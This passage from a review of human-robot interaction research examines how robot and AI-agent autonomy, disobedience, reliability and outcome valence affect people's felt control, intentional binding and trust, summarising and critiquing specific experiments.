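*The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust* (Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2026) studied robots that disobeyed without harming the user. In four online experiments, players chose among boxes that were each worth a certain number of points, and a robot avatar went to collect one. Unlike the people who watched the Vienna videos, the players gave the robot an instruction and saw how it responded.

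| Robot | What it did | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | Collected the box the player had chosen | 1 and 2 |
| Same-outcome autonomy | Sometimes disobeyed, but for the same result | 1 to 4 |
| Helpful autonomy | Sometimes disobeyed to get the player a better result | 1 and 2 |
| Helpful, extra gain | Disobeyed to win the player additional points | 3 and 4 |
| Helpful, loss avoidance | Disobeyed to spare the player a loss | 3 and 4 |
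| Random | Acted at random | 1 and 2 |

Each player met every robot in their experiment and rated how much control they had felt and how cooperative or competitive each robot seemed. In the first two experiments they also rated their sense of joint agency with the robot. Afterwards they played a trust game. In the usual form of this game, a player gives part of a stake to a partner, the amount is multiplied, and the partner decides how much to give back, so a larger transfer indicates more trust. The correlations and p-values in *Supplementary Materials S3* (2026), published with the article, imply that each experiment had 40 people in the analysis.

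In Experiments 1 and 2, players felt more in control of a robot that disobeyed but achieved the same result than of one that disobeyed to help them, but in Experiments 3 and 4 they felt more in control of the helpful robots. Players generally trusted helpful robots more than the same-outcome robot, except when the helpful robot's attempts to avoid losses were unreliable.

Woźniak and colleagues report that trust was unrelated to felt control, but their data rule out only a strong general link, not a weak one. The supplement gives 14 correlations between the two, one for each robot in each experiment. They average about 0.16, and 11 are positive. Only two are statistically significant, both for the same-outcome robot (0.46 in Experiment 1 and 0.36 in Experiment 4), but with 40 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.31 to be significant.

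Players' ratings of the helpful robot's cooperativeness and of joint agency also clustered around two separate values, so an average would describe few players well. Some apparently saw the robot as a partner looking out for them, and others as a machine that ignored them. People may be reacting to why they think the robot disobeyed. In unfinished research that Woźniak describes online in *Robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, people watch a robot that seems to be helping them, opposing them or broken, and early results suggest that their brains respond differently to each.

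### Why the ranking reversed

By one measure of actual control, the players in the first two experiments judged their control correctly. In an invented example, boxes hold 10 or 20 points, and each robot disobeys half the time when it has a reason to. The same-outcome robot swaps a box only for another of equal value, so choosing a 20-point box always yields 20 points and choosing a 10-point box never does. ΔP, the difference between those two probabilities, is 1 − 0 = 1. The helpful robot upgrades half of the 10-point choices to 20 points, so ΔP is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Players earn more with the helpful robot, but their choice makes less difference to what they earn.

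This can't explain why players in Experiments 3 and 4 felt more in control of the helpful robots. One likely reason is that these experiments left out the obedient and random robots, so players were comparing only robots that could disobey. Woźniak and colleagues conclude that felt control depends on both a robot's autonomy and the context in which people experience that autonomy.

An obedient robot would probably get the highest ratings and lower those of disobedient robots. That alone would not change which of two disobedient robots was rated higher. For the order to flip, players must also have judged the robots by a different standard. When one robot always obeys, players can easily see how far the others depart from their instructions, and the same-outcome robot departs less because it still delivers the points they chose. When every robot disobeys, obedience distinguishes them less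 clearly, and players may pay more attention to whether they got what they wanted.

The idea of weighted cues can express this. Let felt control be a weighted average of two scores between 0 and 1, one for how closely the robot kept to the order and one for how good the result was:

felt control = *w* × match with the order + (1 − *w*) × quality of the result

In an invented example, the same-outcome robot scores 0.7 for match and 0.5 for result, and the helpful robot scores 0.4 and 0.9. If *w*, the weight on match, is 0.8, the same-outcome robot has the higher total, 0.66 to 0.50. If *w* is 0.3, the helpful robot has the higher total, 0.75 to 0.56, although neither robot's behavior has changed.

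However, other things changed besides the set of robots. Experiments 3 and 4 introduced the robot that prevented losses, which may have made results matter more to the players. They also contained two helpful robots and only one same-outcome robot, so disobedience now normally meant helping. To isolate the effect of the comparison set, an experimenter would have to randomly assign players to a version of the game with or without the obedient and random robots, keeping everything else the same.

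Until someone does this, a single rating of control is hard to interpret. A participant who rates their control over a disobedient robot as 4 out of 7 could mean that they felt less control than with the obedient robot, or more than with the other disobedient ones. The rating also depends on the person. In Experiments 3 and 4, participants' control ratings for different robots correlated at 0.48 to 0.88, so people who felt more in control of one disobedient robot tended to feel more in control of the others too. In Experiments 1 and 2, ratings of the obedient robot did not correlate significantly with ratings of any other robot.

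Researchers could make scores easier to compare by including the same obedient robot in every study and reporting how far the others score below it. They could also separately analyse scores for the first robot each person meets, before the other robots have given them a standard for comparison. But people would then judge that robot by their own standards, perhaps from a robot vacuum cleaner or a science-fiction film.

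### The right result by the wrong movement

The same-outcome robot gave players what they wanted in a way they had not chosen. Caspar, Desantis and colleagues (2016), in *The Sense of Agency as Tracking Control*, tested a small-scale version of this. Participants hid their right hand under a table and wore a sensor glove that made a humanlike robotic hand on the table copy their finger movements. They learned that pressing one key with the index finger produced one tone and pressing another with the ring finger produced a different tone.

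In the test trials, the robotic hand moved either the same finger as the participant or the other one, and the tone was either expected or wrong. The hand's movement did not predict the tone. Caspar and colleagues measured intentional binding using participants' estimates of the delay before the tone. According to Wegner and Wheatley's theory, the hand's movement should not matter as long as the tone matches the participant's prior thought. Caspar and colleagues expected it to matter because they suspected that the mind tracks each step between an action and its result.

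The table shows the average delays that 15 people estimated in the second experiment, where the true delays were 800 or 1,100 ms. The figures for the wrong finger are derived from the published averages.

| | Expected tone | Wrong tone |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic hand moved the same finger | 878 ms | 930 ms |
| Robotic hand moved the other finger | 923 ms | 918 ms |

The expected tone produced stronger binding only when the hand had moved the same finger as the participant. After the hand had moved the wrong finger, the choice of tone made no difference. When the tone was right, a wrong finger lengthened the estimate by 45 ms, nearly as much as a wrong tone did after a correct movement. In recordings of brain activity, an early response to the tone was also smaller for expected than for wrong tones only when the hand had moved the same finger. A smaller response is typical of effects that people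 produce themselves.

The first experiment, with 16 people and shorter delays, is less convincing. Caspar and colleagues report the same interaction between finger and tone, but when the tone was right, the wrong finger did not significantly weaken binding. The published averages also imply almost the same difference between tones whichever finger moved, which contradicts the reported interaction, so one of the numbers may be a misprint.

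Caspar and colleagues also did not ask participants how much control they felt. They speculate that people rating their control attend mainly to the result, while binding is more sensitive to the steps leading to it. Other experiments with virtual hands give mixed evidence on whether the result or the steps matter more. In *The Sense of Agency Is More Sensitive to Manipulations of Outcome* (2016), David, Skoruppa and colleagues disturbed either the movement of a virtual hand or the sound that followed a tap, and found that disturbing the sound had the larger effect. In *Freedom to act enhances the sense of agency* (2020), the sense of agency fell both when a virtual hand moved the opposite way and when the goal was not reached.

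The robotic hand was also supposed to copy the participant exactly, so any deviation broke a rule they had learned over hundreds of key presses. Someone who sends a household robot for a cup usually has no particular route in mind, so a detour should matter less to them. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) note that people increasingly tell robots what to do rather than how to do it, so a robot may carry out a task in a way they did not expect. Their 82 participants took part in a virtual military mission with a robot that reached its goal in an unexpected way, but they studied how trustworthy the robot seemed, not how much control people felt.

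### Disobedience that follows a rule

A robot that gets an order wrong in the same way every time is easier to manage than one that gets it wrong now and then. Mubin and Bartneck (2015), in *Do as I say*, had people steer small LEGO robots with spoken commands such as "go forward" and "turn left". The robot had to visit four coloured rectangles, and each visit unlocked one shot at a target. A hidden experimenter operated the robot, which behaved in one of four ways:

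| | Got the job done | Made uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Obeyed every command | Always turned the wrong way on one of the two turn commands |
| Unpredictable | Got 30% of commands wrong, but apologised and corrected itself | Got 30% of commands wrong |

The 23 people in the analysis finished sooner with a predictable robot, gave it fewer commands and waited longer between commands. They also spent longer on a tedious task that they believed would calibrate the robot's hearing. They had to say when two tones were the same, but the tones always differed, so the task ended only when they lost patience or misheard. Mubin and Bartneck interpret these results as signs of greater patience with a predictable robot. Giving the robot a humanoid torso made no significant difference.

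Some participants whose robot always got one turn wrong stopped using that command. They lost little actual control, because a robot that can only turn left can still face right after three left turns. Once users have learned the rule, they can send the robot anywhere. Random errors allow no such workaround, so the user has to watch every move.

The study did not measure users' sense of control, so it can only suggest how predictability affects it. Each version of the robot had only about six users, and the unpredictable robots' mistakes were more frequent as well as less regular. A fairer test would compare a robot that disobeys every third command with one that disobeys a third of commands at random. Both would make mistakes equally often, but users could learn to anticipate only the first robot's mistakes.

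### Robots that respond to cues the user never gave on purpose

Some robots act autonomously but adjust to the user's natural behaviour instead of waiting for orders. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit control. It analyses comments from people who had tried two such robots, both built to feed people who can't easily feed themselves.

The first system, WAFFLE, chooses when to deliver each bite. The user wears glasses with a motion sensor and a contact microphone, which pick up head movements, chewing and speech. The robot arm pauses while the user is busy and advances when they seem ready. Fifteen people without motor impairments and two people with motor impairments compared it with a robot that came when they opened their mouths and one that delivered bites at fixed intervals. The second system, CRAFTT, uses a camera to look for signs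 of discomfort in the user's face, head and gaze, and changes how fast the arm approaches and how far away it stops. Twenty-six people without impairments compared it with a version that did not adapt.

Many participants felt in control although they had given no commands. Of the comments about control, 11 of 15 for WAFFLE and 13 of 15 for CRAFTT described feeling in control when the robot seemed to respond to them. Many CRAFTT participants noticed that the robot reacted to them, even though they did not know which version was adapting, and one felt able to stop it just by reacting.

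These participants had some actual control. If the arm waits while the user chews and advances when they stop, its timing depends on what the user does, whether or not they mean to steer it. A robot that delivers a bite every 30 seconds gives them no influence over the timing. An arm that arrives just as the user wants another bite also meets Wegner and Wheatley's conditions of priority and consistency, so the user may feel that they summoned it.

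People felt less in control when the robot misread them. WAFFLE sometimes failed to detect that a person was still chewing, so people had to watch it, and some felt they had to sit unnaturally still. A few preferred opening their mouth because it was a clear signal to send. Some CRAFTT users preferred the version that did not adapt because it was more consistent. They had less influence over the arm but could predict it better, which seems to have mattered more to them.

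Sahaï, Pacherie and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*, suggest a general reason why people find machines hard to predict. People seem to predict a human partner's actions partly by simulating them in their own motor system, and this appears to work poorly for machines that do not move or look like humans. For example, a patient knows from experience that a person feeding them will slow down on seeing a wince, but has to learn how a feeding system that uses a camera and an algorithm will respond.

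The comments are better evidence of what affects felt control than of how large the effects are. One researcher sorted all the comments about each system, starting from themes the team expected to find. Some members of the team had also helped to build the robots. The WAFFLE participants were asked directly which version made them feel in control, but the CRAFTT participants were asked only which robot they would choose and why. The researchers therefore inferred the CRAFTT participants' feelings of control from remarks on topics such as being understood.

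### AI agents that act on a computer

An AI agent that writes code or sends messages can depart from its instructions in all these ways, but few experiments have measured how much control its users feel. Much of the recent research on these agents is about trust, efficiency or privacy, and control comes up mainly as a design concern.

One exception is *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), which covers agents that use large language models to communicate with other people for the user. One version asked for approval at every step, another never asked, and a third asked only when it detected a possible privacy risk. Users reported more control over the agent that asked only when it detected a risk than over the one that always asked, even though they had less direct oversight of it.

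The researchers argue that constant approval does not engage people's sense of control, while a request at a risky moment lets them spot a problem and respond. A simpler reason may also be that a person who approves 20 harmless steps never sees what a refusal would have changed, so the approvals feel meaningless. When the agent stops before sharing a home address, the user can see that their answer matters. But this works only if the agent detects the risk. If it fails to and shares the address, the user may still feel in control, even though they were never asked.

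There is even less evidence on agents that act without being asked. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and Lazaro (2025) had 18 programmers use an assistant that started helping on its own, based on their activity in the code editor. It made them more efficient than an assistant that waited for a prompt, but it also disrupted their work. A version that showed where the assistant was and what it was working on caused less disruption and made the programmers more aware of what it was doing. Pu and colleagues describe trade-offs between this kind of help and users' control, sense of ownership of the code, and understanding of it.

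People differ in how much initiative they want a system to take. In interviews reported in *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, some care workers wanted a robot to stay inactive until explicitly ordered to act, while other workers could imagine robots that needed little or no oversight. People may object less when a coding assistant makes an unwanted suggestion, which they can delete, than when a robot starts to lift a patient without being asked.

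*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that being able to reject what an AI has made does not by itself give a person control over the action the AI carries out. Someone may ask an assistant to firmly decline a friend's invitation and get back a warm, apologetic draft, because that is how they have written to this friend before. They can refuse to send it, but if every new draft is just as apologetic, they have no control over what the message says.

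Researchers also disagree about how to measure agency with AI tools. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), a study of a creative tool, participants answered a questionnaire on whether the tool and each of its features increased, preserved or reduced their sense of agency. These questions require a comparison but leave the baseline up to the participant, so a user who normally draws by hand and one who normally types prompts into an image generator could have the same experience and give opposite answers.

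Ratings and binding can also change in opposite directions. Le et al. (2026) tested whether merely believing that a virtual agent is present changes the sense of agency. According to PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, participants reported feeling less in control with a virtual partner than when they worked alone, much as Ciardo and colleagues had found with the robot Cozmo. Yet binding was stronger with the virtual partner, which PsyPost describes as a stronger unconscious sense of agency. Given the doubts about what binding measures, the ratings are the better guide to how much control participants felt.

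## What do bad results, negative feedback and failures do to felt control?

When someone sends a robot for tea, things can go badly in three ways. The robot may bring the tea they chose, but it is too bitter to drink, which is a bad result of their own choice. It may bring good tea but remark that they drink too much of it, which is negative feedback from the machine. Or it may drop the cup on the way, which is a failure at its task.

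If a user orders tea from an autonomous system and the cup is dropped, this suggests that ordering tea does less to produce tea than the user thought. Bitter tea or an unkind remark doesn't suggest this, so if these also make people feel less in control, the feeling depends partly on outcome valence, meaning whether a result is good or bad for the person who acted.

### Losing money and hearing unpleasant sounds

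Takahata, Takahashi and colleagues (2012), in *It's Not My Fault*, used money to test the effect of bad results. Participants first learned that one tone meant a gain of 500 yen, another a loss of 500 yen and a third neither. They then played a simple slot game with a stake of 3,000 yen. On each trial they pressed a key when they liked and heard one of the tones a quarter of a second later. They used the clock method to report when the press or the tone had occurred. Until they answered, they knew the result only from the tone. A picture of a coin then confirmed the gain or loss.

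Pressing the key always produced a tone, but the computer chose which one regardless of what the players did. Even so, the 22 people in the analysis showed weaker binding when the tone meant a loss than when it meant a gain or nothing. Binding did not differ between gains and neutral tones, so winning did not strengthen it. When the tones came without a key press, their value did not affect how people judged their timing, so it is unlikely that people simply misjudge when any unwelcome sound occurs.

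Takahata and colleagues interpret this as a self-serving bias, the tendency to credit oneself with good events more readily than with bad ones. On this account, people weaken the link between themselves and a result after they learn it is bad. The slot players could not have done this earlier, because they didn't know which tone was coming.

The alternative is that people feel less agency because they *expect* a bad result. *Effects of emotional valence on sense of agency require a predictive model* (Yoshie and Haggard, 2017) compared the two explanations with 36 Japanese students. Each key press produced a human voice expressing either a negative emotion (fear or disgust) or a positive one (achievement or amusement). In some blocks the voices were all negative or all positive, and the students knew which to expect. In mixed blocks, negative and positive voices came equally often and at random.

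When students knew whether the voice would be negative or positive, binding was 56 ms weaker for negative voices than for positive ones. In the mixed blocks, where they didn't know, the difference was only 1 ms. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 29 ms weaker to 27 ms stronger, so the experiment may have missed a modest effect in these blocks. But the difference was significantly larger when the voices were predictable, as it should be if the predictive account is correct.

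Actual control can't explain this pattern. Pressing the key always produced a negative voice in the all-negative block but did so only half the time in the mixed block, so students had more control over negative voices in the all-negative block. Yet binding for those voices was 37 ms weaker there. Yoshie and Haggard suggest that people may distance themselves emotionally from an act when they know it will have an unpleasant effect.

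### How to tell the two accounts apart

The two experiments conflict, because the slot players showed weaker binding after losses even though they could not predict them. *Emotional valence, sense of agency and responsibility* (2016) had earlier also found an effect of surprise. Positive voices strengthened the part of binding that depends on hearing the outcome, but only when participants could predict neither whether a voice would come nor whether it would be pleasant.

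Yoshie and Haggard try to reconcile their results with that experiment by suggesting that people may have to be sure their action will produce *something* before they can use a prediction about whether the result will be pleasant. However, this doesn't explain the slot game, where a tone followed every press. The stakes may matter more, since a loss leaves the player poorer, while a stranger's cry of disgust does the listener no harm. People may therefore have more reason to disown a loss after the event.

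A better test would include trials on which people expect a good result and get a bad one, or the reverse. For example, players could learn that one key usually wins and another usually loses, and the experimenter could then examine the rare exceptions. The table shows how strong the sense of agency should be on each kind of trial under each model, including the comparator model, in which only the match between prediction and result matters.

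| Expected result | Actual result | Self-serving account | Predictive account | Comparator model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Good | Bad | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Bad | Good | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Bad | Bad | Weak | Weak | Strong |

Only the self-serving account predicts a strong sense of agency after an unexpected win, so such wins are especially useful for comparing the accounts. Each account could also be partly right, in which case both the expectation and the result would affect the sense of agency.

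Even a clear effect of the actual result on felt control would not prove that people are protecting their self-esteem. They may instead be inferring from a bad result that they were not in control, the same goal-directed inference made by the students who steered a dot. To test this, an experimenter could ask onlookers to rate how much control the player had. Onlookers have no self-esteem at stake, so if their ratings fell as much as the player's own after a loss, self-esteem would not be needed to explain the drop.

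### Ratings usually fall, but binding varies

*The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation* (Kaiser, Buciuman and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on emotion and agency. In most studies that asked them directly, people reported more agency after good outcomes than after bad ones. This held for pleasant and unpleasant chords, happy and angry faces, gambling results and feedback on steering tasks. Prediction can't fully explain these ratings. In the experiment by Oishi and colleagues, for example, success raised control ratings even though people could not predict it.

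Several studies of binding matched the slot game result, but others found no effect of valence. Moreton, Callan and Hughes (2017), in *How much does emotional valence of action outcomes affect temporal binding?*, found no significant effect with positive and negative emoticons in one study or with human faces in another. The review lists further null results from two studies by Barlas and colleagues, one by Kulakova and colleagues, and one by Herman and Tsakiris. Predictability did not have a consistent effect either. Beck and colleagues found stronger binding for predictable electric shocks than for unpredictable ones, the reverse of what Yoshie and Haggard found for unpleasant voices.

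More recent work suggests an effect on average. *Feeling in control when things go well* (Mariano, Devoto and Zapparoli, 2025) combined the results of binding experiments and found stronger binding for positive than for negative outcomes. The analysis covered 21 studies and more than a thousand participants, according to *Did you know that the control you feel influences your action?* (2025), an article by the Bial Foundation, a funder of the research. The pattern reversed in some contexts, such as when the outcome was morally charged or physically painful. This reversal is hard to reconcile with a simple self-serving account, since people would most want to disown a harmful act.

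A larger meta-analysis of 75 studies, *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), separates the two shifts that make up binding. Valence was among the factors that influenced how far the perceived time of the outcome shifted towards the action. The shift of the action towards the outcome depended mainly on how voluntary the action was. These results fit the experiment with voices, where valence affected only the perceived time of the sound, better than they fit the slot game, where losses affected both shifts.

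Whether an outcome is good or bad can move ratings and binding in opposite directions, as the presence of a virtual partner can. Reis, Weller and Muth (2022), in *To follow or not to follow*, found that when people received advice before choosing, good outcomes raised their ratings of agency, while bad outcomes strengthened binding. In *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency*, however, ratings depended on whether participants acted freely or under orders, not on how things turned out. Binding was stronger after good outcomes than after bad ones only when participants acted under orders.

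*Control and Consequence*, a doctoral thesis (Giersiepen, 2025), reports an experiment in which participants performed a continuous movement task with varying amounts of noise in the controls. Both noise and negative feedback lowered control ratings, and negative feedback had a stronger influence than positive feedback. The effects of noise and negative feedback were additive, so negative feedback lowered ratings by about the same amount however noisy the controls were. In its simplest form, cue weighting predicts that feedback would have a larger effect when the controls are noisier, because people should rely more on feedback about the result when their own movements are a poorer guide.

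How bad a result seems also depends on what the person hoped for. In *Divided Attention and Processes Underlying Sense of Agency*, participants felt less in control when the experimenters marked a goal for them than when there was none, perhaps because they could then fail to reach it. The same experiment suggests that people judge control by performance automatically, while comparing their actions with the effects takes attention. A user who is busy with something else while a robot works may therefore judge their control mainly by the robot's results.

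A bad mood alone may not have the same effect. The review by Kaiser and colleagues describes a study in which a stressful social test did not change people's ratings of agency over unrelated, neutral events. But some studies found weaker binding after experimenters put people in a bad mood. If the result for ratings holds up, a user who comes home angry should not feel less in control of a robot that does what they ask.

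### When the machine responds badly

A machine can also react to a person in an unfriendly way without causing that person any loss. Lombardi, Roselli and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of facial expression and communicative gaze of a humanoid robot*, studied such reactions in three experiments with the robot iCub. Participants looked at a screen to one side and then turned to face the robot, which detected the turn through a camera in its eye and reacted. They then estimated the time between the start of their head movement and a later event.

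| Experiment | People analysed | What the robot did | Event that ended the interval | When estimates were shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | Smiled or made a sad face | The facial expression | No significant difference |
| 2 | 27 | Looked at the participant or looked down, then smiled | The smile | When it looked at the participant |
| 3 | 35 | Combined each face with each direction of gaze | The robot saying "Go" | When it looked down, if gaze varied from trial to trial |

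A sad face made no difference in either experiment that included one. The robot's gaze had opposite effects in different experiments. In Experiment 3, participants' estimates averaged 1,072 ms when the robot looked down and 1,180 ms when it looked at them. But gaze had no significant effect in the block of that experiment that repeated the conditions of Experiment 2, with a constant smile and varying gaze.

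Lombardi and colleagues suggest that the strength of a social signal matters more than whether it is pleasant. This explanation is hard to test, because either direction of gaze can count as the stronger signal once the result is known. The timing of the robot's movements may also have contributed to the results. In Experiment 2 the smile came when the robot had finished moving, whereas in Experiment 3 its reaction always lasted 1,200 ms. If the robot took longer to look down than to look up in Experiment 2, participants' longer estimates may have been accurate.

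The experiments also can't show whether the robot's reactions changed how much control people felt, because participants didn't rate their control and no condition presented the same events without their action. A sad face may not have been a bad outcome for them, since they weren't trying to make the robot happy.

*The Fundamental Attribution Error in Human-Robot Interaction* (Horstmann and Krämer, 2022) provides a clearer case of an unfavourable judgement. In this online study, 394 people watched a short film about soil and then took a quiz given by Pepper, a humanoid robot. They believed they were talking to it live, but they were watching recordings. The ten questions were deliberately hard, such as how big grains of sand are. After every two answers, Pepper either praised participants warmly or told them how badly they were doing. As with other rigged feedback, the comments did not depend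 on their answers.

Half of the participants read that the robot Pepper made up its own comments, and half that programmers had written them in advance. Those who believed the robot was autonomous attributed more agency to it (2.43 compared with 1.90 on a scale from 1 to 5) and held it more responsible for what it said (1.97 compared with 1.48). The tone of the comments had a much larger effect on how sociable the robot seemed, with average ratings of 3.88 out of 5 when it gave praise and 2.27 when it gave criticism. Knowing that programmers had written the criticism did not significantly raise the robot's sociability rating.

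Horstmann and Krämer see this as a sign of the fundamental attribution error, in which people explain behaviour by someone's character and overlook the circumstances. But participants did not overlook the programmers. Even those who thought the robot was autonomous rated its responsibility well below the middle of the scale. They may have called the robot impolite simply because its words were impolite, without blaming it for them.

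The study provides little evidence about felt control, although its measure of agency came from the Sense of Agency Scale. Horstmann and Krämer reworded the scale's statements to describe the robot, for example that Pepper was in full control of what it did. A high score therefore meant that the robot seemed to be an agent. They did not ask participants how much control they felt themselves. To test whether criticism lowers felt control, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same quiz result, vary only the robot's comment on it, and then ask separately about control over the answers and control over the robot.

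### An aid that is often wrong

In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) predicted that people would feel more in control when an aid was unreliable, because they would have to do more of the work themselves.

They recruited 40 people and analysed 34, excluding six whose time estimates barely followed the real delays. On each of 432 trials, participants saw a cloud of moving dots for less than a second and had to avoid it by pressing a left or right arrow key. They chose the key themselves on some trials and had to press the one the computer chose on others. A sound followed the key press, and they judged the delay by picking one of three durations. They then learned whether the choice had been correct.

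Participants worked with aids at three levels of reliability. The least reliable aid was worse at the task than they were on average, the middle one was about as good, and the most reliable was better. On half the trials, the aid also showed its confidence in each direction as a number. The table shows average results, where binding is the amount by which participants underestimated the delay.

| Reliability of the aid | Binding | Agreement with its choices (1 to 8) | Usefulness (0 to 100) |
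|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 159 ms | 4.94 | 45 |
| Medium | 146 ms | 5.65 | 55 |
| High | 127 ms | 6.28 | 67 |

Participants noticed the differences in the aids' reliability and preferred the more reliable ones, yet binding was strongest with the least reliable aid. Binding at the high reliability level differed significantly from binding at the low and medium levels, which did not differ significantly from each other. Reliability affected binding only when the aid displayed its confidence. On those trials, binding was 184 ms with the least reliable aid and 121 ms with the most reliable one.

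These figures show the effect of working with an aid that people have learned to expect mistakes from, not how people feel just after it fails. Participants judged the delay before they learned whether the choice was correct, so a mistake on one trial could affect only later ones. They could learn to expect mistakes because they saw a tick or a cross after every trial, unlike a driver whose assistance system fails silently.

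The computer's reliability did not change participants' actual control either. They could press whichever key they liked on free trials and had to follow the computer on forced trials, regardless of how good its advice was.

### Does extra effort explain the stronger binding?

Vantrepotte and colleagues argue that people put in more mental effort when they can't trust the aid, and that this effort strengthens their sense of agency. The displayed confidence would help them decide when the effort is needed, which could explain why reliability mattered only on those trials.

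Other research gives the idea some support. Kaiser and colleagues review learning experiments in which binding was stronger on the trial after an error, when people tend to tighten control over their actions. In *Enhancing Agency in Individuals with Depressive Symptoms*, people gave higher agency ratings when a task demanded a lot of effort rather than a little, even if they missed the target. But that study measured ratings rather than binding, and the experiments on errors did not show that effort was what changed after an error.

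The data on the unreliable aid fit the explanation less well. Difficulty had no significant overall effect on binding, even though hard trials should take more effort than easy ones. Participants chose correctly on 67% of hard trials and 94% of easy ones. The difference in binding between the worst and best aids was also larger on easy trials (37 ms) than on hard ones (25 ms), although an unreliable aid should cause the most extra work on hard trials, because people hardly need help on easy ones.

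The forced trials raise another doubt. When the aid did not display its confidence, binding was 156 ms if the computer chose the key and 121 ms if the participant did. People presumably put more effort into choosing for themselves than into pressing a key the computer had picked. A stronger sense of agency on forced trials would also be surprising because Mariano and colleagues found that binding is usually stronger when people choose freely.

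A simpler explanation is attention, which can also shorten time estimates. The least reliable aid may have displayed confidence values that were harder to interpret, such as 55 for left and 45 for right, and participants may still have been thinking about them when the sound came. This would explain why reliability mattered only when the numbers were visible, and the shorter estimates would then not be a measure of felt control.

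Vantrepotte and colleagues did not measure effort directly, and they left out ratings of control because these might have influenced what people said about the aid. They suggest using effort ratings or eye-tracking in future work. Researchers could also pay people more for correct answers while they use a reliable aid. If effort strengthens binding, binding should increase with the payment. In another test, the computer could start the delay without a key press. If the delay still seemed shorter with an unreliable aid, attention would be the more likely cause.

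Effort might also strengthen only the feeling of having to exert control, which Pacherie distinguishes from the feeling of being in control. Binding alone can't separate these feelings, but asking people to rate each one could.

### When the failing thing looks like one's own hand

People using a brain-computer interface may not be able to tell whether they or the machine failed. In *Mine Works Better* (Ziadeh, Gulyas and colleagues, 2021), 22 students tried to pop balloons in virtual reality by imagining that they were clenching their right hand. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. If the computer recognised the imagined movement, either a virtual hand closed around the balloon or two blocks pressed together on it. If not, nothing moved and a buzzer sounded. Each student made 30 attempts with the hand and 30 with the blocks.

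Students succeeded on just over half of their attempts to pop balloons in both the hand and block conditions. The hand felt much more like part of their own body than the blocks did (4.5 vs. 2.5 on a 7-point scale), but control ratings did not differ significantly (4.6 for the hand and 4.2 for the blocks). The share of balloons that students popped accounted for 27% of the variation in their control ratings, while how far the hand or blocks felt like their own accounted for 17%.

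In interviews afterwards, sixteen students said they had found a technique that worked, often about halfway through the first condition, and later failures then upset them more. "I did this 10 s ago, why can't I do it now?" one asked. Nine said losing control felt worse with the hand than with the blocks. One student described feeling "betrayed by my own body", while another said the blocks were arbitrary and didn't matter.

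Some students blamed themselves for failures that the computer may have caused. Ziadeh and colleagues had set the system to respond only when it detected the right brain activity for half a second without a break, so that it would not pop balloons by accident. This made it more likely to miss genuine attempts, and neither the students nor the researchers could tell which failures were such misses. The cause is usually easier to see with a household robot. If a user clearly asks for a cup and the robot drops it, the user has little reason to blame their request.

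The questionnaires only partly support the idea that failure is worse with a lifelike hand. Average frustration was almost the same in both conditions (3.7 for the hand and 3.6 for the blocks). A follow-up analysis suggested that control ratings depended more on success when students saw the hand, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance. If the effect is real, a lifelike hand makes people feel more in control when it works and less when it doesn't, and these effects could largely cancel out in a group that succeeds about half the time.

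## How do people react when they feel they have lost control?

Some of the students popping balloons became upset when they lost control of a virtual hand. Psychologists have proposed at least four other reactions to losing control, and each leads to a different prediction about someone whose robot keeps bringing bowls instead of cups.

| Reaction | What it might do for the person | What the robot's owner might do |
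|---|---|---|
| Seeing a mind in the machine | Make its behaviour easier to explain and predict | Conclude that the robot dislikes cups |
| Compensatory control | Restore the sense that the world is orderly | See patterns in unrelated events, or put more faith in a god with a plan |
| Reactance | Win back a freedom that something has threatened | Insist on the cup, override the robot or switch it off |
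| Learned helplessness | Nothing, since the person expects all action to be useless | Stop giving orders, even after the robot has been repaired |

These reactions can occur together, since an owner who thinks the robot is stubborn may resist it more. They can also conflict, because reactance should make the owner give more orders and helplessness fewer. Robot researchers have looked most closely at anthropomorphism, attributing human traits, intentions or feelings to something nonhuman.

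### Why a mind might help

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) sets out an influential theory of anthropomorphism. According to this theory, people are more likely to anthropomorphise something when their knowledge of human beings comes easily to mind and seems to apply, as it does to a robot with a face. They also do it more when they want company, and when they strongly want to understand, predict and influence their surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation. When a robot does something unexpected, its owner has a reason to want an explanation and so should become more inclined to see a mind in it.

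*Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) suggests why seeing a mind in a machine would satisfy that wish. If people attribute intentions to something, they can see a pattern in its odd actions. Knowing what it wants or believes also helps them predict what it will do. And people know human beings, especially themselves, better than anything else, so they have a ready model for reasoning about an unfamiliar machine.

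Waytz quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett on how such a prediction works. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, if a robot brings a green cup instead of the blue one, its owner might assume that the robot wants to bring clean cups and believes the blue one is dirty. The owner would then expect the robot to bring the blue cup once someone has washed it.

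When people predict a robot's behavior by guessing what is in its mind, the prediction is only as good as the guess. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) describes a robot that moves away when a person approaches. The person may think the robot is frightened or is politely making room. A frightened robot should keep its distance, while a polite one should come back once the person has passed. Someone who picks the wrong explanation may therefore be no better at predicting the robot than before.

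### Unpredictable gadgets, dogs and robots

Waytz and colleagues tested the role of effectance motivation in a series of studies published in 2010. In one, people who said their computers malfunctioned more often also attributed more of a mind to those computers. This correlation doesn't show that malfunctions were the cause, because people who already think of their computer as moody may be quicker to notice or remember its faults.

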